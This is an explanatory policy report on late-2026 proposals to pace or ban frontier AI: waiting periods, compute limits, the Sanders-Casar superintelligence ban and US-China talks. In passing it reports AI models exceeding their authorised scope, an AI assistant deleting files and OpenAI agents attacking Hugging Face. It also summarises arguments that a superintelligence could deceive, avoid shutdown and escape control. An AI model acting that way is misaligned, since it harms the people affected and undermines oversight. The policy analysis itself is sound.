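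Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that alignment alone might not be enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Suppose a perfectly aligned system recommends redesigning a country's power grid for reasons that no engineer can follow. The government can't check whether the advice is good, so it must either take it on trust or do without it.

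The proposed limits on superintelligence would be set relative to people's abilities and would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved.

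To place the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that came next. If p were always one-eighth, the perplexity would be 8, the same as for a choice among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own results over time.

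Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A legal threshold based on training compute misses those gains too. OpenAI also calculates its perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity is also hard to use for a limit "relative to people", because a model's score at predicting text does not measure how far it exceeds a person at science or persuasion.

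The proposal does not specify where the first limit would lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman described the proposal as a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI wants shared standards among developers and gives governments no specific role, while Amodei wants a law. The two plans could still be compatible, because Amodei welcomed the use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure, and an agency carrying out his fifth principle would need such a measure.

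### What the companies have delayed

Both companies had already delayed some of their work.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model, the long first stage of training | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones | 14 days after training |
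| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No end date |
| OpenAI | Training of GPT-6 Astra | A little over two weeks, before its release in September |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September, for a period its statement does not give |

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

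Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, The Business Times reported. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which makes up for part of the delay. It used the time to move dozens of engineers from capability research to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

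Google seems to have kept up its pace despite Hassabis's support for Amodei. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a site that is not a strong source, reported four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quoted Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

### How much a wait would slow successive models

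A 90-day wait does not delay the next model by 90 days, because the developer can go on working with its older models in the meantime. The delay depends on how much better the new model is at research:

extra days = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

METR's finding gives a rough upper bound on how much progress a company would currently lose from the wait. If AI help doubles the speed of research, a company that lost all such help for 90 days would lose about 45 days of progress. The actual loss would be smaller because the wait covers only the newest model.

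The table uses invented figures for two situations. In the first, the new model makes research 25% faster than its predecessor did, and with its help the next model takes 120 days. In the second, self-improvement has accelerated sharply. The next model would take 120 days with the old model's help but 12 with the new one's, because the new model works ten times as fast. Both assume that computing power doesn't run short and that the developer starts each model as soon as it finishes the last.

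| Wait | Time to next model if the new one is 25% faster | Time to next model if the new one is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 123 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 132 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 138 days | 93 days |

A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow development by only 10–15% under conditions like today's, but by a factor of about five to eight if self-improvement took off. This is how a control rod should work, with little effect until the reaction speeds up. The wait also limits how often improvements can feed back into research. If each model must wait 90 days before helping to build the next, only about four successive models a year can build on one another, compared with 26 if the wait is 14 days.

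In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) attacked Anthropic's 14-day wait for adding too little time. Häggström assumed that six more generations would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Six waits of 60 to 90 days could add 12 to 18 months if each new model was so fast that almost no progress happened without it. At today's speeds, the same waits would add only about two and a half to three and a half months. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

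A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, with no model "significantly" more capable than the one before. To prevent this, a law would have to compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

### Why a company may not slow down alone

A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race. Suppose Alder and Birch, two invented developers, compete for a market worth 100. They share it equally if they move at the same pace, but if only one slows down, the other takes 80. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 15% if one races and 20% if both race, and each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. The table shows each company's share of the market minus its expected loss.

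| | Birch slows down | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down | Alder 45, Birch 45 | Alder 5, Birch 65 |
| Alder races | Alder 65, Birch 5 | Alder 30, Birch 30 |

Alder does better by racing, whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. So they both race and get 30 each, although they would have got 45 each if both had slowed down. Evaluators who confirmed that Birch was slowing down would not change Alder's choice, because Alder would still gain 20 by racing. A law would change Alder's choice if the penalty for racing was more than 25.

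The result is different if each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 400. Alder would then get 30 by slowing down alongside Birch and only 20 by racing ahead, so it would slow down if it was sure that Birch would too. If Birch raced, Alder would still race, because it would lose 30 by racing and 40 by slowing down alone. In this version, trustworthy information about what the other is doing could be enough to get both companies to slow down. OpenAI describes a similar problem in its statement. It says it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards, which embedded evaluators could tell it.

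Nobody outside these companies knows which version is closer to the truth. There are also more than two developers, and each one that stays out of a slowdown makes it less attractive to the rest. A meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, according to a passage from Anthropic in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

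An agreement among US developers could also break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among competitors to delay better products could look like a cartel restricting its output. Good intentions are a weak defence; in 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei accepted in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

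Each company may still decide on its own to wait, and companies may lobby together for a law. They also have some room to agree on common testing methods. The legal risk is greatest if they agree on how fast to advance or when to release a model. OpenAI's plan comes closer to such an agreement than Amodei's because it relies on standards that developers share. If Congress imposed the same waiting period on every company, they would be obeying a statute and would not need an agreement.

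### Whether liability and competition are enough

Zuckerberg argued that companies already have enough incentive to be careful, because they are liable for harm and compete for customers who want safe products. The autumn's events give his argument some support, since Anthropic and OpenAI delayed work although no law required it. Meta had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Investors did not clearly react badly to caution either. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but one day's trading is weak evidence, and the shares were recovering from a fall the week before.

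Amodei agrees with part of the argument. His "Race to the Top" theory is that a company with good safety practices attracts talented staff, so its rivals copy the practices. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them. But he does not think the effect is strong enough by itself, and he wants regulation as well as liability.

As the payoff table shows, competition rewards safety when customers can see a fault and suffer from it. A programmer whose AI assistant deletes files will switch to another product. By contrast, the attack on Hugging Face did not result from its choice of product, and customers elsewhere had little reason to know how OpenAI ran its tests. When most of the risk falls on outsiders, a company can win customers by moving faster.

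Liability would correct this if companies could pay for all the harm they caused, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm to society is $100 billion, but the developer expects to pay at most $10 billion, so it would take the risk for any gain above $10 billion, even when society would lose. Zuckerberg's argument works much better for smaller accidents that a company can pay for.

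The developers' own statements also count against him. OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but one would expect the opposite if competition rewarded caution. Companies that ask for regulation may have commercial motives, such as burdening smaller rivals, but OpenAI's complaint is consistent with its incentives.

### Objections that the plan is too weak

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, called Amodei's proposed waiting periods "too fast", Common Dreams reported. He said the policies would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and would not stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The table of waiting periods partly supports his claim. Once self-improvement took off, a developer with a 90-day wait would produce a new model every 93 days, compared with 120 days before, so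 progress might be faster than it is now even with the wait in force.

Amodei could answer that an agency could lengthen the wait, and that his fifth principle would stop a model whose safeguards had not kept up. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that such a check would work. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to any scheme that lets a company proceed once it convinces outside auditors that its model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on loose judgement while under pressure to approve, and companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

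Checking each model before deployment would also miss other dangers. Thieves could steal a company's research methods even if the company never deployed anything harmful. A developer that plans to stop just before the danger point may take longer to stop than expected and go past it.

These criticisms apply to Amodei's fifth principle and OpenAI's thresholds, which depend on somebody judging whether safeguards are adequate, but not to the waiting period, which needs no proof of danger. Westover wants a much stronger version, in which developers could not use any model made in the previous six months for AI research. In the scenario where a new model is ten times as fast, older models would finish its successor before developers could use the new model for research. The successor would therefore take at least 120 days, no less than before self-improvement took off, which would meet Yoon's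 objection. Westover also suggests capping the computing power used for AI research, possibly at zero.

Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to lose the technology's benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation in the essay for that last belief, and wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part.

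## Calls to stop, from the 2023 pause letter to the bill to ban superintelligence

Some people think a slower pace is not enough and want work on the most powerful AI to stop, temporarily or permanently. Their proposals have become stricter since 2023, when the pause letter asked companies to wait six months. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and could send people who built it to prison for up to 20 years.

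### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted laboratories to spend that time agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They also wrote that governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed early on, among them Musk, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the total later passed 30,000.

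No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so six months might have made little difference to his company. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months were over. The request was also hard to put into practice. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so other developers could not tell exactly where the limit was, and nobody had the job of checking. The proposed pause was about as long as OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4 before releasing it.

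Some heads of AI companies later said they would slow down if others did, including Hassabis in January 2026 and Amodei in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. The bill, which Sanders introduced in March 2026, would have stopped the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Companies could still have trained models in the data centres they already had.

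### The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

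Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement had no end date. It also applied only to a system that did not yet exist, not to ordinary AI. That made it easier to sign, since a company could support it and still sell better chatbots.

The first condition is very demanding. The statement does not say how many scientists make a consensus, and AI researchers disagree about much simpler questions, such as whether they want development to speed up or slow down. They would also have to agree that something nobody had built was safe. A critic could fairly call this an indefinite ban. Supporters of the statement can reply that the burden of proof belongs on whoever wants to take the risk, as it does with a new medicine. But a company can test a medicine on a few volunteers first, and there is no equivalent small trial for a system that might escape.

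### The case for a complete halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California want much more than a pause. Yudkowsky was among the thinkers who warned early this century that self-improving AI could rapidly exceed human oversight, according to the encyclopaedia article *Superintelligence ban*. He thought the 2023 letter asked for too little, so he didn't sign it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue roughly as follows.

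1. Engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and nobody writes the system's aims into it.
2. The resulting aims fit the training only loosely. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost none.
3. A superintelligence with aims of its own would use the planet's energy and materials to pursue them, which would kill people even if it bore them no malice.
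4. People could not defeat it, because it would use methods they could not foresee.
5. Nobody would get a second try. Engineers have to develop their methods on systems too weak to kill everyone, and then rely on them the first time a system is strong enough.

They conclude that all countries should stop together. They suggest that nobody be allowed to run more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that states use force if necessary to uphold this limit.

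The fifth step is a serious problem for any policy based on testing, including audits and embedded evaluators. The second and third steps are easier to dispute because developers, unlike evolution, can look inside a model, retrain it and choose its training examples. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that good behaviour under supervision is little evidence of what a system would do once it could escape.

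Their title also claims more certainty than a chain of five steps easily supports. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is about 33% likely (0.8^5). Most people would still accept drastic measures to avoid a one-in-three chance of extinction.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Sanders announced his plan on 3 September 2026. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. A bill in Britain had the same aim, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

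- A pause: nobody could develop advanced systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had safety rules and reviews in place. The bill provides for a yearly adjustment of the figure.
- Prior approval: once the pause ended, developers would submit plans to the department before starting work and need its final approval before public release.
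- A ban on superintelligence: this would be permanent unless Congress passed another law.
- A ban on precursors: nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six listed traits that could lead to superintelligence.

The pause would apply from the same computing threshold as the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, which is a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. That is also lower than the limit in the 2023 letter, which called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

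The president would appoint the department's head, and a board of experts would advise the department. The department could inspect models and order developers to change a dangerous system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Under the bill to ban superintelligence, company decision-makers and individuals outside companies could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. The sponsors compared these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reported that other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years, and that the government could dissolve a company and seize its assets. The Frontier Act, by comparison,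 reserves its ten-year prison terms for people who wilfully defy an emergency order.

Employees at leading AI companies signed statements of support. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who was not speaking for his employer, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

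### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and Brockman said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that matches people. Under the first definition, the bill might have banned such a model. By 23 September, a system had to exceed people "across most domains", according to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

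Suppose evaluators test Osprey, a hypothetical AI system, in 100 fields. It beats every expert in 40 of them, beats a typical professional but not the best ones in another 30, and does worse than a typical professional in the last 30.

| Definition | Is Osprey a superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025: far better than everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
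| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026: matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | Yes |
| Sponsors' announcement, 23 September 2026: exceeds people across most domains | Yes if compared with typical professionals (70 fields), no if compared with the best (40 fields) |

Somebody also has to choose the 100 fields, and a developer would prefer fields in which its system did badly. The bill's alternative test, whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, avoids lists but is harder to apply, because nobody can safely try it. The problem is serious in a criminal law because US courts can strike down one that does not make clear what it forbids.

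Trump has added to the confusion. In September he told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His term covers all AI, including systems that are not superintelligent in the bill's sense.

Supporters of the ban can reasonably reply that the definition would rarely decide a case, because the compute limit and the approval process would stop most developers long before a court had to rule on whether a machine was superintelligent. A regulator could also publish standard tests, and courts already apply inexact terms such as "reasonable care".

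The precursor traits are a greater problem because they would matter immediately. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the first trait as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors had said in their announcement that current models could automate research to build smarter AI. Other traits include deceiving people, avoiding shutdown, hacking without authorisation and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

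Tom's Guide wrote that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That may be true of the weakest ones, but many language models can deceive people when a user tells them to. Because the ban extends to possession, it could also apply to someone who has only downloaded an open-weight model. Casar says he wants to halt such abilities immediately, so the bill is partly meant to cover some current models. Congress would still need to specify how strong an ability must be before the ban applies. A model that fixes a line of code for an AI researcher and one that runs a whole laboratory both accelerate research, but only the second seems to justify a 20-year sentence.

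### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

A number such as 10^25 is much clearer than "superintelligence", but it becomes less strict every year as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. At a threefold gain, the computing needed after *t* years is

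computing needed today ÷ 3^t.

A model that takes 10^26 operations today is ten times over the limit. It would fit under the limit once 3^t reached 10, so

t = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

A model 100 times over the limit would take twice as long, about 4.2 years. If AI systems sped up research enough to raise efficiency ninefold a year, the tenfold saving would take just over one year.

A yearly adjustment can offset this only if the department lowers the limit as fast as efficiency improves. The table shows what that would require. Its last column uses the 2022 chips from the earlier example.

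| Years from now | Computing power that a fixed limit is worth, in today's terms | Limit that would hold capability steady | 2022 chips needed to reach that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10,000 for a month |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,300 for a month |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 for a month |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 41 for a month |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10^29 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 1 for five days |

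The adjustment would work fairly well for the first few years. A developer could gain up to a factor of three between one adjustment and the next, or up to nine if the department used year-old measurements. But after five years the department would have to watch anyone with a few dozen old chips, including many universities and small companies, and after ten years anyone with a single chip.

Efficiency may not keep tripling for that long, and methods that work for huge models may help small ones less. But the trend is clear enough that a compute limit can only be a temporary barrier. It also doesn't affect models trained legally under last year's higher limit.

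Supporters can accept all of this and still want the limit. Several years might be enough to negotiate a treaty or make progress on alignment. The ban on precursors would also apply to a small model with one of the dangerous traits, so the bill does not rely only on counting operations.

### Whether the work would move abroad

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. If only American companies stopped, Chinese laboratories could overtake them and build the same dangerous systems, leaving the world with the same risk and the United States with less influence over it.

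Casar replied to this in three ways in an NPR interview, WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). He compared the race to one in which whoever crosses the finish line falls off a cliff. He said that American restrictions would make the US a more credible negotiator. He also argued that Chinese models train on the output of American ones, so strong US rules combined with export controls would slow development in China too. Sanders has pointed to Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev as proof that rivals can make such deals, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*.

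The cliff comparison is convincing only if superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it. Someone who fears a Chinese superintelligence that obeys the Chinese government would still want to build one first. The nuclear precedent is also a poor match for a pause that one country begins alone, because Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that both countries would cut their missiles.

Casar's point about Chinese models training on American ones is better, although it only delays the problem. The time a rival needs to draw level with a paused leader is

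rival's lag ÷ the share of its speed that it keeps.

If Chinese developers were eight months behind (an invented figure) and progressed at half speed without new American models to learn from, they would catch up in 16 months. The bill's pause might well last longer than that. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator that Congress created in 2010, opened a year later and took another year and a half to issue its main mortgage rules. A new AI department would have to hire scarcer experts and write harder rules.

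The length of the pause would also depend on the president. The pause would end once rules were in place, so a president who disliked the law could appoint a department head who would write weak rules quickly. This makes a long delay less of a concern, but it also means the pause could end without making anyone safer. The permanent ban would remain, although the same department would enforce it.

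### Lost medicines and discoveries

The day after the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause and for a ban on artificial superintelligence. A social media user who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI-powered research might save his life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Even a temporary pause could delay that research until it was too late to help him.

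Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Much useful scientific AI is small. ESM3, a 2024 model that helps scientists design new proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the limit, so its developer could have built it during the pause.

The yearly adjustment weakens this reply over time. If the department divided the limit by three each year to keep up with gains in efficiency, a new model the size of ESM3 would exceed it after 2.1 years, unless the rules exempted specialised models. The ban on precursors could reach such models even sooner. Designing viruses to kill drug-resistant bacteria takes some of the knowledge needed to design a biological weapon, and the bill would forbid a system that gave substantial help with designing such a weapon.

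General-purpose models are a harder case, because researchers increasingly use them to read papers, write code and plan experiments. A pause would forgo whatever the next generation would have added, though researchers could keep using existing models unless the precursor ban removed those too. Supporters accept this loss because a delayed cure can still save later patients. Whether they are right depends on how much the bill would reduce the danger, as in the example of Anna and Ben. Nobody knows how large the loss from the permanent ban would be, because nobody can yet describe the cures that only a superintelligence could find.

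### Reintroduction and narrower bans

Both versions of the bill were still in committee in early December 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill that month, when Democrats take control of both houses. Ansari, one of the House sponsors, wants a pause to be a priority on the first day. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", so he would almost certainly veto the bill.

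Some Democrats favor a narrower ban. Casar himself said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement could be an important priority and might attract Republicans. Ro Khanna, who had raised concerns about SB 1047 in 2024, announced plans for a temporary ban on AI that improves itself and changes its objectives without human input. The ban would last until the government had rules in place, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. He would also create a federal agency with auditors inside every frontier laboratory and make it a crime to disable safeguards.

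A narrower ban would leave most products and medical research alone and would not need to define superintelligence. It would still have to define self-improvement, a term that the Sanders–Casar bill uses only once and does not define, as Reason noted. The words "without human input" would be easy to get around, because a developer could let a model design, train and test its successor and then have an employee click a button to approve the result. To prevent this, a law would have to specify how much of the work people must do or understand themselves.

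## Proposals for an international agreement

Trump's main objection to limits on AI is that China would keep developing it without them. The Indian Express reported that in September 2026 he suggested to Jensen Huang, in a phone call heard by a conference audience, that a slowdown would help Beijing. A treaty could address this objection by slowing both countries together. By early December 2026, however, the United States and China had agreed only to hold talks and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents.

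### Whether American restraint would give China the lead

The best version of the argument against restraint goes like this.

1. The country that leads in advanced AI will gain a decisive military and economic advantage.
2. Chinese developers are close enough behind to overtake American ones that slow down.
3. The Chinese government will not hold its developers back in return.
4. An authoritarian government with that advantage could dominate other countries, and it might take fewer precautions against losing control of AI.

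If all this is right, American restraint does little to prevent extinction and makes tyranny more likely. People who fear extinction can therefore accept the argument, and Anthropic accepts much of it. In a paper describing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules. Its head of national security policy, Chhabra (2025), advised senators to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China.

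Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not obviously win a war, since manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. This is a serious problem for the first step, which assumes that the winner's AI would obey, as does the objection to Casar's cliff comparison.

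There is some evidence on the second step. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, wrote that it was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. But in September Kimi K3 scored 44 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for Anthropic's best model, and a Hindustan Times opinion column, *The Jensen Huang Panic*, claimed that the US lead was widening. Such comparisons leave out unreleased models.

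How much the United States could slow down depends on the size of its lead. If Chinese developers keep up the pace that American ones would otherwise have set, the lead lasts for

lead ÷ (1 − American speed as a share of Chinese speed).

| American policy | American speed as a share of Chinese speed | How long a seven-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A 90-day wait before new models help with research, under conditions like today's | 87% | About four and a half years |
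| Half speed | 50% | 14 months |
| A full pause | 0% | 7 months |

The first row uses the earlier example in which a 90-day wait stretched the time between models from 120 days to 138. A wait would be much riskier if self-improvement took off. In that example, a developer that had to wait would produce a model every 93 days, and one that did not would produce a model every 12. Suppose an American company that had to wait reached this stage seven months before a Chinese rival that did not. When the rival reached it, the American company would be only a little over two models ahead, and the rival could catch up in about a month if it had enough chips. The China argument is therefore weak against a modest slowdown now, but strong against a unilateral slowdown once self-improvement takes off, which is when slowing down would matter most.

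Many other rules barely affect the race. A company can publish its safety tests and report incidents without losing much time, and protecting its models from theft helps preserve the American lead. The United States could adopt any of these rules without China's agreement.

### What China has said and enacted

China's leaders have endorsed human control of AI for years. Their 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative said AI should always remain under human control, and Xi Jinping repeated this to Donald Trump in November 2026. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese standards committee published a safety framework in 2024 that discussed AI systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and competing with people for control.

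The framework is guidance that companies may ignore. China's main binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and registration for many public services, and focus largely on what a chatbot may say. They do not apply to systems that a company uses only internally. This is the same gap as in Europe's law, since an unreleased model can also escape.

The Chinese government has reason to worry about loss of control, because an uncontrollable machine would threaten its power too, but it distrusts American proposals. A Tsinghua University scholar argued in Inquirer's *AI’s greatest risk* (2025) that countries now compete to define the danger. The United States stresses existential risk from frontier models, which makes its own companies essential partners in any solution. China calls AI safety a "global public good" and objects to a few countries managing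 it. The scholar would accept these differences and let countries test different systems of rules, but that would help little if one country's system failed to contain a model that could spread everywhere.

Amodei wants coordination with China and tighter controls on its chips, an approach that does not make trust easier. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Falcucci objected that Amodei could not expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". He suggested starting from what both countries stand to lose, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in their arms talks.

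### The US–China dialogue

At the White House in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The US announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI" instead of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The agreement does not limit what either country may develop.

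The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against illusions about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told other leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China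 had probably reduced the chance of safety talks. Beijing could see the Trump administration fighting over chips and did not know whom to talk to. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The incident channel may be more useful for preventing a war than for preventing loss of control. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the caller has to know what happened, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A government would also have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival, and the published terms include no deadline for doing so.

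### The United Nations and a US-led watchdog

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives were urging the UN to act. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but the United States, China and the three other permanent members can each veto them. It therefore cannot restrain either of the leading AI powers without that country's consent.

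The UN's scientific panel has the more modest purpose of reporting every year on AI's risks and opportunities. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and its 40 experts serve as individuals. Their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and they do not cover military uses. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A shared assessment could help with the dispute over what the danger is, but the panel cannot inspect a laboratory or demand its test results.

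Demis Hassabis has proposed an AI watchdog led by the United States. Most frontier developers are American, so such a body could begin work without waiting for a treaty. But China would be unlikely to admit inspectors who answered to Washington. Hassabis had earlier favoured a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which China might accept more readily but which would take much longer to set up.

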